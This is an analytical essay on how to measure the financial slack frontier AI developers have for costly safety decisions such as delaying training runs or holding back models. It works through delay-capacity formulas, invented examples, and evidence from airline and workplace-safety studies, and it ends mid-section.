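# Measuring how much financial slack frontier AI developers have for costly safety decisions

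## What financial slack is and which safety decisions use it up

Financial slack is the money an organisation could lose or forgo before it had to cut its operations, default on a debt or raise new money on bad terms. The idea comes from the study of ordinary firms. Frontier AI developers are the few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Slack matters for them because some of their safety decisions are expensive. A developer that delays training a model, or finishes one but does not sell it, must still cover the cost of staff, interest and, above all, computing power, much of which it ordered years in advance.

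Anthropic faced a small version of this choice in February 2025. Its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about to go on sale when members of the safety team warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people might be able to use it to make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He held the model back for tests, a decision he called painful. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, the tests took almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and the release went ahead slightly late.

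The bills behind such a choice have since grown. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI, one of its suppliers of computing capacity, about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered everything Anthropic ordered, which is expected in December 2026 according to the filing. That is roughly $700 million a week, due whether or not a new model goes on sale. Anthropic's income is much less certain. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* highlights the filing's disclosure that most revenue depends on how much customers use, while many infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave the company short of cash and closer to default. Customers can also leave at any time,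 as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A developer that holds a model back for a week gives up the extra revenue the model would have earned, without a matching fall in its bills, though it still gets some value from the $700 million because the same chips keep running older models and research.

### Three kinds of slack

Richard Cyert and James March gave slack its standard definition in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They saw a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, each of whom must receive enough to stay. Slack is the firm's total resources minus those necessary payments. The firm gives slack out in good years as generous wages, dividends or low prices, and can recover some of it in bad years to help it survive. Sigerstad (2004), in *To What Extent Is Slack Conditioned on Munificence?*,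 traces the history of the idea and repeatedly finds the same problem: nobody can observe the minimum each member would accept, so nobody knows at what point a firm has no slack.

In *On the Measurement of Organizational Slack*, Bourgeois (1981) described slack as a cushion of actual or potential resources that lets an organisation absorb pressure and change its strategy. He complained that writers usually discussed slack without trying to measure it, and proposed measures that researchers could take from published accounts. In 1983, he and Jitendra Singh divided slack into three types by how easily a firm can get at it. *Available slack* is money the firm has not yet committed, chiefly spare cash. *Recoverable slack* is money the firm is spending on costs it could cut. *Potential slack* is money it could raise by borrowing or selling shares.

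Each kind of slack has a usual measure, and Marlin (2014), in *Industry Influences On Organizational Slack*, applied these measures to 353 American manufacturers. He measured available slack partly by the current ratio, which is cash and other assets that should turn into cash within a year, divided by debts due within a year. He measured recoverable slack by dividing overheads, and separately research spending, by sales. He measured potential slack by comparing debt with equity (the owners' stake), reasoning that a firm with little debt has room to borrow. The average current ratio was 1.9 among food companies and 3.8 among electronics makers. A ratio that is comfortable in one industry may therefore be low in another, and AI developers have no settled norm.

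The standard measure of recoverable slack works especially badly for frontier AI developers because it treats research spending as money they could free up. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing, less than a third of it on serving customers and most of the rest on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A developer that stopped the research would still owe much of the money. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade. It also reported that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of this or would have to pay regardless of use (an arrangement called take-or-pay), a figure that IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* repeats. Unless the developer can resell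 the capacity, cutting research recovers far less than the ratio implies.

A narrower definition from finance avoids some of these problems. Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf (1984) counted cash, other liquid assets and unused borrowing power as financial slack. For an AI developer, the most dependable part is its liquid funds: cash, short-term investments and credit that a lender is already obliged to provide. Money the developer only hopes to raise should be counted separately, because investors may be unwilling to provide it when the developer needs it.

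### What each safety decision costs

A costly safety decision is a choice made for safety that delays or reduces revenue or adds expense. The costs fall in different places.

| Decision | Sales | Computing capacity | Added expense | Lead over rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a training run | No loss at first; the next model's sales start late | Idle if no other work can use the chips | Small | Shrinks by up to the length of the delay |
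| Hold back a finished model | Lost from the planned release date | Partly idle if bought for the launch | Further testing | Shrinks in the market, less so if staff use the model internally |
| Withdraw a model on sale | Stop at once; some customers may not return | Idle until other models take up the demand | Refunds and support | Shrinks in the market |
| Move computing power or staff to safety work | Lost if the chips would have served customers | Stays busy | Small, since the developer already pays for both | Shrinks if other research slows |
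| Refuse a customer | Lost for that customer | Free for other customers | Screening and enforcement | Shrinks if the customer's money goes to a rival |

Delaying a training run is an unusual safety decision because it doesn't withdraw any product from sale. In November 2026, when Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, Amodei described the sacrifice in terms of competitive position. He said American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A lost lead does not appear in a company's accounts, except perhaps later as sales lost to competitors.

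Of the safety decisions that use up slack, withdrawing a model is the most abrupt. The clearest recent case followed a government order. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and business customers lost access without warning (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Complying with a government order is not a costly safety decision in the sense used here, but sales would stop just as suddenly if a developer chose to withdraw a model.

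The cost of moving computing power to safety work is easy to miss because the developer gets no extra bill. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and has more demand than it can serve. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. At that average, moving a dollar's worth of chip time from customers to safety research gives up several dollars of revenue, while taking it from a training run loses no sales today. Postponing a training run can also cost less than it appears to, because the freed chips can serve waiting customers, and revenue might even rise for a few weeks. This works only while demand exceeds supply and the chips suit both training and serving customers.

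Refusing customers can also reduce revenue. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* cites Anthropic's estimate, from the filing, that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Applied to the $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Strict enforcement for safety would probably cost less than this, because some of these customers are likely to be rival developers training their own models on Claude's answers, whom Anthropic has commercial reasons to refuse anyway, and because other paying customers could use the freed capacity.

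### Reading a developer's accounts

Anthropic's headline loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but its cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The figures differ because profit is revenue minus costs under accounting rules, which count changes in value as well as payments, while cash flow is money in minus money out. About $72 billion of the loss came from convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares its lenders could claim, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the company although no money leaves it. Cash burn, the amount by which cash paid out exceeds cash taken in, is the figure to use when judging whether a developer can pay its bills. Together with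 liquid funds, it indicates how many months a developer could last.

A company can also have large obligations that do not appear on its balance sheet, which lists what it owns and owes on a given day. A contract to buy computing capacity in 2029 is mostly left off because the supplier has not delivered anything yet. Companies disclose these compute commitments elsewhere in their filings. Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion, about half of it due to be spent through 2030, according to Mint. A separate entity can also hold the debt that finances a developer's computing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes one that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Anthropic does not owe this debt itself, but its rent is the entity's income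 from the chips.

Valuation, the share price multiplied by the number of shares, is the least informative measure of financial slack, though headlines favour it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's valuation reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026 and had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. That fall of some $700 billion did not reduce the company's cash and short-term investments, which were about $132 billion at the end of June, before the listing. Valuation does affect how much slack a company could gain by selling new shares. New shares equal to 5% of Anthropic would raise $100 billion at the $2 trillion valuation and $65 billion at $1.3 trillion, assuming so large a sale did not itself push the price down.

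When a company raises equity by selling shares, it never has to repay the money; the buyers own part of the company and accept the risk of a loss. When it borrows, it must pay interest and repay the loan by a set date, and missing either payment is a default. A developer with $10 billion of new equity therefore has more room for a bad year than one with $10 billion of new loans, even though both have the same amount of cash. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Anthropic can therefore borrow, but on worse terms than the safest companies get. Convertible notes begin as debt, but the company no longer has to repay them once the lender converts them into shares.

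### Being able to pay and being willing to

A developer's accounts can help show whether it could afford a safety decision, but money only partly determines whether it would make that decision. In February 2025, a week's delay was very unlikely to bankrupt a company about to receive billions from investors, but Amodei found it painful because of the competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing on whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. A developer with a year's expenses in the bank can be just as stuck in this dilemma as one with little money.

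The two questions affect each other. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the law requires it to balance investors' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. This gives managers legal freedom to choose a costly delay. It could also lead some investors to pay less for the shares, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested. Each new share sale would then raise less money. Holding slack can also put managers under pressure, because owners compare returns across companies and may want idle money put to use, one of the penalties for slack that Sigerstad lists.

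Evidence of developers' willingness to bear costs for safety comes mostly from their statements and past conduct. In an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes has, but says that at other times it has not. He was more sceptical when he read the company's prospectus in October. He thought Anthropic was playing down its readiness to bear real costs for safety, and concluded that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic unilaterally postponed its next training run.

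## Calculating how long a developer could finance a delay

A developer considering a delay needs to estimate how many months it could pay for. Nobody appears to have published a measure of financial slack for that purpose, though several researchers have come close.

The closest economic models track computing power instead of money. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a developer divides a growing stock of chips among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Extra time helps only if the safety research uses it to reduce risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, adds a regulator who limits how much service customers lose and how late a new capability can arrive. If full-speed development carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, moving chips from customers to early safety research cuts it to 51% in the model's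 baseline. Neither model tracks the developer's cash. The chips Gan takes from customers are the ones that bring in revenue, so a developer short of cash might be unable to afford the policy.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers as having limited willingness or ability to give up usefulness for safety, but takes the ability as given. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers developers' means and finds little evidence that the major ones are judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the damages a court might award. But a company that could survive a large one-off award might still be unable to go a year without a new product.

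### The formula for delay capacity

Delay capacity is the longest delay a developer could finance before its liquid funds fell below a set minimum. The calculation starts with those funds. *Methodology And Assumptions*, by the rating agency Standard & Poor's (2014), has strict rules for what to include that suit this purpose well. It excludes credit that a bank has promised only verbally and credit lines that would become extremely expensive in a crisis. It counts a credit line only up to the amount the company could draw without breaking the loan's conditions.

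The next step is to subtract a minimum balance. A company can fail before its account reaches zero, because suppliers and lenders see trouble coming. The same agency (S&P Global 2021) says the critical point may come when many of a firm's trading partners stop dealing with it or its shareholders refuse to put in more money. Outsiders cannot observe that point in advance, so the minimum is a judgement. Three months of costs is a reasonable starting point.

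The remainder is the developer's spare funds. To find how long they would last, the developer projects its revenue and costs for each month of the delay. It can't avoid some costs, such as computing it has agreed to pay for whether or not it uses it, interest and repayments on debt, and the pay of staff it needs. It can cut others, such as marketing, new hiring and computing rented by the hour. Payroll is easy to cut, but a developer that dismisses researchers during a safety delay may lose the people who were meant to do the safety work.

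Lease payments on computing equipment count as unavoidable costs even when another company has guaranteed them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lease of Google's chips, which Broadcom partly guarantees, runs for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and it covers much of any remaining shortfall. The guarantee protects the lenders and makes the computing cheaper for Anthropic, but it doesn't let Anthropic skip a payment.

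In symbols, let L be liquid funds at the start and M the minimum balance. For month t, let R be revenue, U unavoidable payments and C the other costs that remain after cuts. Cash burn in that month is

B(t) = U(t) + C(t) − R(t)

and delay capacity is the largest number of months T for which

L − [B(1) + B(2) + … + B(T)] ≥ M

provided the balance has not dipped below M in any earlier month. When burn is the same every month, this simplifies to

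Delay capacity = (L − M) ÷ B

If burn is zero or negative, the developer is covering its costs and cash sets no limit on the delay.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has $60 billion of funds and a minimum balance of $20 billion. It takes in $4 billion a month and spends $6.5 billion, so its funds fall by $2.5 billion a month. The $40 billion above the minimum would last 16 months.

That figure applies only if the delay does not affect sales. If holding back a model cuts revenue by a quarter, to $3 billion a month, burn rises to $3.5 billion a month and delay capacity falls to 11.4 months.

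Now suppose that $15 billion of the $60 billion was conditional funding, which investors will pay only once the model is on sale. Spare funds drop to $25 billion and delay capacity to 7.1 months. Strictly, the $15 billion never belonged in liquid funds. But companies tend to announce the full size of a funding round, and an outsider who counted the full amount would overestimate delay capacity by more than four months. Conditional funding is especially unhelpful for safety because the delay itself stops the money from arriving.

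Cutting costs recovers only part of the loss. If the developer could save $0.5 billion a month from the first day, it could finance a delay of 8.3 months instead of 7.1.

Standard & Poor's divides a company's sources of cash by its uses of cash instead of counting the months its cash would last. To earn the agency's "strong" grade, a company needs a ratio of at least 1.5 over the next twelve months and above 1.0 over the twelve after that. If the invented developer has all $60 billion in hand and doesn't delay, its ratio is 2.0 in the first year, when it burns $30 billion. In the second year it has $30 billion left to cover another $30 billion of burn, so its ratio is exactly 1.0 and it narrowly misses the grade. With the delay, its first-year ratio is 1.4 and it clearly misses. The agency also checks whether a company would still have enough cash after a 30% fall in earnings, or 50% for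 its top grade. This test doesn't work for a developer that spends more than it takes in, because it has no earnings to lose, so the sensible substitute is to test a fall in revenue.

### Customers who return and customers who don't

A delay could reduce a developer's revenue by a quarter, either temporarily or permanently. For the invented developer, that is a loss of $1 billion a month. If it starts a six-month delay with all $60 billion available, it has $39 billion at the end. It can then continue for another 7.6 months before reaching its minimum balance if customers return at once, or 5.4 months if they never return. The temporary loss totals $6 billion, while the permanent loss costs another $12 billion in every later year. A developer should therefore project its cash well past the end of the delay, especially if it postpones a training run, which reduces sales only later.

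Evidence on how customers behave is limited. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined three model releases on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Use of each new model jumped immediately and settled within a few weeks. A late release can therefore win customers quickly, but so can a rival's release during the delay. Some new models took users from existing ones, while others seemed to bring in new demand. A new Claude model drew users mainly from an older Claude model in the same class. A developer that delays such a model loses less than the model's expected sales, because many customers would keep paying for the old one.

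Individual users seem to have little loyalty. In a survey for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4% of 170 active users had used two or more AI assistants, though the sample was more technically minded than the public. Businesses that have built a model into their software may move more slowly. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that demand for older open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, continued after their makers had released newer ones. This may be because customers had already tested the older versions and tuned their software to them. The data are a snapshot, so they can't show how quickly customers leave. Still, it seems reasonable to project the two groups separately, with subscribers leaving and returning quickly and business customers doing both slowly.

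### Why a figure for a single date flatters

The 16-month estimate assumed costs stay level, but compute commitments usually grow as suppliers deliver more equipment. In the chip lease that Epoch AI describes, lenders expected to release their money in about 16 stages over just over a year, as the equipment arrived.

Suppose the invented developer's monthly costs rise by half after a year, to $9.75 billion, while its revenue stays at $4 billion because it has no new model to sell. It uses up $30 billion of its $40 billion in the first twelve months. The remaining $10 billion lasts less than two months at the new rate, so its delay capacity is 13.7 months instead of 16.

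The start date of a delay matters even more. The table below assumes that revenue and costs both grow by 50% a year until the delay begins. The delay then cuts revenue by 25%, and revenue and costs stay flat until it ends.

| When the delay starts | Monthly revenue before the delay | Monthly costs | Monthly burn during the delay | Delay capacity if new investment keeps funds at $60bn | Delay capacity with no new investment |
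|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $4bn | $6.5bn | $3.5bn | 11.4 months | 11.4 months |
| In one year | $6bn | $9.75bn | $5.25bn | 7.6 months | 1.9 months |
| In two years | $9bn | $14.6bn | $7.9bn | 5.1 months | None |

Sales for the developer in this table grow 50% a year, yet after two years $60 billion would pay for a delay less than half as long as it would at the start. The developer also has to keep raising money to have that $60 billion. Without new investment, it would reach its minimum balance less than three months into the second year, even with no delay. A useful estimate would therefore give delay capacity for several future dates, using the payments already set in the developer's contracts.

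### Buying compute before demand is known

A developer's spending commitments can exceed its revenue because it has to order computing power before it knows how much it can sell. Dario Amodei explained the problem in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Reserving data centres takes a year or two. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was around $10 billion a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could therefore order $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027. But Amodei said that if revenue then turned out to be only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

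The arithmetic supports him. A shortfall of $200 billion a year is about $17 billion a month, which would use up the hypothetical developer's $40 billion of spare funds in 2.4 months. If growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion against a bill of $1 trillion, and the same $40 billion would last about 16 days. Fivefold growth instead of tenfold would also be ruinous, because it would bring in only $250 billion.

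A safety delay can do the same financial damage as an overly optimistic forecast, because both make revenue arrive later than planned. A developer that bought enough computing for its most optimistic forecast could finance only a short delay, even if the forecast was right. How long a developer can finance a delay therefore depends largely on purchases it made a year or two earlier, perhaps before anyone knew what the safety problem would be.

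Amodei described profit margins as the buffer between buying too much computing and buying too little. In his simplified example, a developer spends $100 billion a year on computing. Half of it serves customers and earns $150 billion, and the other half trains new models. Ignoring other costs, the developer makes $50 billion, so its revenue could fall by a third before it no longer covered the computing bill. A developer with thinner margins would start burning cash after a smaller fall in revenue.

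Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, doubted that caution made sense for a developer that expected extremely capable AI within a few years. He argued that such a developer could use spare computing for its own research, and that a rival that bought more would gain an advantage. Amodei accepted that buying more had some benefit, but thought it was not worth the risk of bankruptcy. His argument leaves out that a developer could resell capacity, or renegotiate with suppliers that would rather be paid late than lose a customer. These remedies would work best if only one company had misjudged demand, because if the whole industry had, many companies would be trying to sell capacity at once.

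Amodei also had a commercial reason to describe lower spending as prudent. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reported his remarks alongside the far larger spending plans of the big technology companies, including Amazon's $200 billion of capital spending in 2026. By May, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, according to Epoch AI, and by October its long-term commitments had reached about $900 billion.

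### Putting a value on a volatile valuation

A valuation is not cash, so it adds to delay capacity only if the developer sells new shares, which dilutes (reduces) the existing owners' stake. The amount raised is roughly

Valuation × (1 − discount) × share of the company sold

The discount lowers the headline valuation to the price investors would pay when the developer needed the money, and it should be larger in a downturn. The next table applies three discounts to the invented developer, whose headline valuation is $400 billion, including the new money.

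| Market conditions | Discount | Raised by selling 5% | Extra months of delay at $3.5bn a month | Share sold to raise $20bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | $18bn | 5.1 | 5.6% |
| Strained | 35% | $13bn | 3.7 | 7.7% |
| Downturn | 65% | $7bn | 2.0 | 14.3% |

The 10% discount matches a real case. In April 2026, brokers estimated that private trades in OpenAI's shares valued the company at about $765 billion, a tenth less than the $852 billion in its latest funding round, according to Мінфін's *Ажіотаж навколо Anthropic та тінь трильйонного мега-IPO SpaceX* (2026). Even the lower valuation may be too high, because some sellers found no buyers. Gestión's *Acciones de OpenAI pierden atractivo frente a las de su mayor rival* reports that one broker could not sell about $600 million of OpenAI shares to any of its hundreds of institutional investors. Yet at around the same time, OpenAI announced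 it had raised $122 billion. One explanation for the contrast is that existing investors sometimes buy into a new round to avoid upsetting the founders, then try to sell some of their shares elsewhere. The price in a successful round is therefore weak evidence of what new investors would pay in an emergency.

Research on private companies supports discounting a developer's reported valuation by about a third under strained conditions. *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) examined 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Those valuations averaged 48% above estimated fair value, which puts fair value about a third below the reported figure. Reported valuations are higher because they treat all shares as equal to the newest ones, which often give their buyers special protection against losses. A developer under strain might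 still raise money at its reported valuation by offering more protection, but its existing shareholders would bear the cost. Listed developers need a discount too, since Anthropic's valuation fell by about 35% within weeks of its first day of trading.

A downturn can be much worse. Shares in many private companies fell 60% to 70% from their peaks between 2022 and 2024, according to Мінфін. The amount a company can raise can also fall faster than its valuation. In late 2026 OpenAI cut its target valuation by 11% and the amount it sought by a third, and still had trouble closing the round, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*.

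*Financial Distancing* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) found that early-stage venture investment in the United States fell by 38% in the first two months of the COVID-19 pandemic, while late-stage investment changed little. This is somewhat reassuring for frontier developers, which are closer to the late-stage group, but they need far larger sums than the companies in that study and have fewer possible investors.

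A safety delay could also lower the valuation if investors took it as a sign of lost sales or a dangerous product. It is safer to calculate delay capacity from liquid funds alone and report the effect of a discounted share sale separately.

### Distance to default

Credit analysts have a standard way to estimate the probability of default from a volatile valuation. *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (Merton, 1974) models a firm with a single debt due on one date. The firm defaults if its assets are worth less than the debt on that date. Otherwise it repays the debt and the shareholders keep the rest. A share therefore works like an option to buy the firm's assets for the amount of the debt, so analysts can use option-pricing formulas to estimate the value and volatility of the assets from the share price.

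The distance to default measures how far the firm is from trouble, in standard deviations:

Distance to default = [ln(V ÷ F) + (μ − σ²/2) × T] ÷ (σ × √T)

Here V is the value of the assets, F the debt, μ the expected yearly growth of the assets, σ their yearly volatility and T the years until the debt is due. A larger distance means a lower probability of default, which is calculated from the normal distribution.

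Suppose a developer's assets, including its expected future business, are worth $400 billion, with a volatility of 60% and no expected growth. It has $100 billion of debt due in a year. Its distance to default is 2.0, which implies a 2.2% probability of default. If the assets lose 65% of their value, the distance falls to 0.3 and the probability rises to about 40%. The developer's bank balance and its delay capacity in months stay the same, but it is less likely to be able to replace the money it spends.

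The method works reasonably well for ordinary companies. Bharath and Shumway (2008), in *Forecasting Default with the Merton Distance to Default Model*, found that its formula is useful for forecasting defaults but that a broader model with several other variables predicts them better.

Volatility is also hard to estimate for young AI developers. A private company has no daily share price, and Anthropic has had one only since November 2026. Duan, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Default Probabilities of Privately Held Firms*, studied 29,894 private Korean firms, 1,759 of which defaulted. They estimated each firm's distance to default from listed firms with similar characteristics, and their forecasts were accurate. This approach needs many similar listed firms, and frontier developers have very few.

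The assumption of a single debt with a single due date also fits developers poorly. A developer pays for computing every month and can run out of cash while its business is still worth far more than its debts. Much of that value comes from expected sales and staff, which it cannot sell to pay a bill.

It is also unclear how much of a developer's compute commitments to treat as debt. Adding $200 billion in commitments to the $100 billion debt in the original example, all due within the year, would raise the probability of default from 2.2% to 43%. Counting commitments in full overstates the danger, since the developer would receive useful computing in return, but leaving them out understates it, because the developer must pay even if it has no customers for that computing. Distance to default is therefore better as a warning that investors are losing confidence than as an estimate of how long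 a developer could wait.

### Reverse stress tests

The Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), a set of guidelines from the body that sets international banking standards, defines a reverse stress test as one that starts with failure and works backwards to the scenarios that could cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with a bad scenario and calculates the damage. ICAEW's *What is reverse stress testing*, from a professional body for accountants, recommends the method to businesses generally as a way to find weaknesses that conventional tests may miss.

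The delay capacity formula is easy to reverse. Instead of assuming a fall in revenue and solving for the number of months, a developer can choose the length of the delay and solve for the fall that would use up its spare funds:

Fall in revenue = 1 − (monthly costs − spare funds ÷ months of delay) ÷ monthly revenue

For the invented developer, with costs level at $6.5 billion a month, the results are:

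| Length of delay | Fall in revenue that uses up spare funds, with all $60bn available | The same, if $15bn of conditional funding never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None: it survives with no revenue at all | 42% |
| 9 months | 49% | 7% |
| 12 months | 21% | It runs short even if revenue does not fall |

These figures give managers something concrete to discuss. Even if they can't estimate how likely customers are to leave during a nine-month delay, they may be able to judge whether a 7% fall in revenue is plausible. A fall of that size is clearly plausible if a rival releases a better model in that time. A 49% fall would probably require something more drastic, such as a government order stopping sales or the loss of several very large customers.

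The test should also cover shocks that happen together. A supplier that heard about the delay might ask for a deposit just as investors withheld their conditional funding. Losing $15 billion of funding and paying a $10 billion deposit would leave the hypothetical developer with $15 billion of spare funds, enough to finance a delay of 4.3 months if revenue fell by 25%.

The Basel Committee expects a bank's directors to receive the results and use them in major decisions, including how much funding the bank needs. The best time for an AI developer to use its results is before it signs its contracts. If the invented developer persuaded its investors to drop the release condition, it could withstand a 49% fall in revenue, rather than 7%, during a nine-month delay. It could probably negotiate this change more easily while raising the money than after finding a problem with the model.

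## Whether financial strain made airlines, factories and nuclear plants less safe

Delay capacity matters for safety only if having money changes how carefully a company behaves. Frontier AI is too young to show whether it does, but economists have decades of data on aircraft accidents, workplace injuries and nuclear plants. In most of their studies, companies under financial strain were somewhat less safe, often by 5% to 15%. But nuclear plants became safer after profit-seeking companies bought them, and mines became more dangerous when business was good.

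### Airlines with low profits or heavy debts

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the operating margins of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their accidents in the following year. Operating margin is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. She used a statistical model for counts of rare events and controlled for the number and length of flights, the extra risks of foreign and Alaskan routes, and general improvement in aviation over time. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, equivalent to a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures at the accident rates of the early 1980s.

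This estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, largely because accidents are rare. The average airline had 1.35 a year, and only one fatal accident every six years. The estimated link was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years.

The link also seemed to depend on the airline's size. Among the small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 2% to 3% fewer accidents, but among the six largest there was no clear link. Rose suggested that large airlines could raise money more easily, or that regulators watched them more closely. She had too few accidents to be sure that the groups differed, so she also examined incidents, which are hazards that stopped short of an accident. The same pattern was stronger for incidents, but airlines partly decide which ones to report, and a careful airline may report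 more.

Rose's results for liquidity matter most for measuring slack, but they are less consistent. Working capital, the excess of cash and other short-term assets over debts due within a year, is close to what Bourgeois and Singh called available slack. Medium-sized airlines with more working capital reported fewer incidents, but small and large airlines with more of it reported more incidents. Results for the current ratio were similarly mixed. Her study is therefore only weak evidence about cash in hand, though it is good evidence about profits.

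The effect of debt is harder to predict from theory. *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) showed that debt could raise or lower an airline's spending on safety. The owners of an airline that owes more than it owns have little left to lose, and they keep the savings from skimping on maintenance while lenders bear much of the losses from a crash. But debt can also force managers to run a company more carefully. According to *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), the 1997 paper found some effect of debt on accidents, but only among airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. Such airlines are unusual and may have other problems, such as old aircraft or departing staff, but the result suggests that financial slack matters most when it has almost run out.

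Later studies mostly support Rose. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, used more years of data from after American airlines were deregulated in 1978 and again found that lower profits went with more accidents. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, looked instead at the price of fuel, which makes up 20% to 30% of an airline's operating costs and which no airline controls. He counted 1,628 accidents and serious incidents in the United States between 1990 and 2014. A 10% rise in the fuel price went with 8% to 9% more accidents and serious incidents three months later, or about one extra every two months. Higher interest rates and a more volatile stock market also went with worse safety.

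Stamolampros used industry-wide totals, so he could not check whether the airlines hurt most by expensive fuel also had the extra accidents. The fuel result also held only for a three-month gap, which makes it less convincing than its size suggests.

### Workplace injuries after a loss of cash

Injuries at work are far more common than plane crashes, so researchers can measure smaller effects. Cohn and Wardlaw matched official injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 American companies, which owned about 25,000 of the workplaces in the records. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation) relative to its assets, the increase was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 6.5% more injuries serious enough to keep someone off work.

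The evidence on cash was weaker. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when the researchers compared each workplace with itself in other years. That comparison used only the 7,918 workplaces that appeared in the records more than once, so it could have missed a small effect. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that having more cash makes a company safer.

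Cohn and Wardlaw then found three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety, and compared the affected workplaces with similar ones elsewhere.

| Event | Affected workplaces | Estimated change in injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary tax cut on foreign profits brought home, 2004 | Owned by companies with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer | The researchers had to estimate the size of the windfall |
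| Credit freeze, 2007–08 | Owned by companies with large debts falling due | 11.9% more | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Swings in the oil price, 2002–09 | Non-oil sites owned by oil companies | 8.4% fewer as oil prices rose | Only 150 sites, belonging to 19 companies |

The percentages are the estimated effects of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, equal to about 15% of a company's assets. The events studied changed cash flow by less than that. The tax cut reduced injuries at the affected workplaces by about 2.4%, which the researchers multiplied by 3.6. Each test has a serious flaw, but the flaws differ, so it would be a coincidence if they all biased the results in the same direction.

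*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became less safe after companies broke the conditions of their loans, a breach that lets lenders demand cost cuts. However, a 2003 study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found that companies with more debt broke fewer workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that that study's sample was small and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that cause injuries without breaking a rule.

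### Companies close to a target

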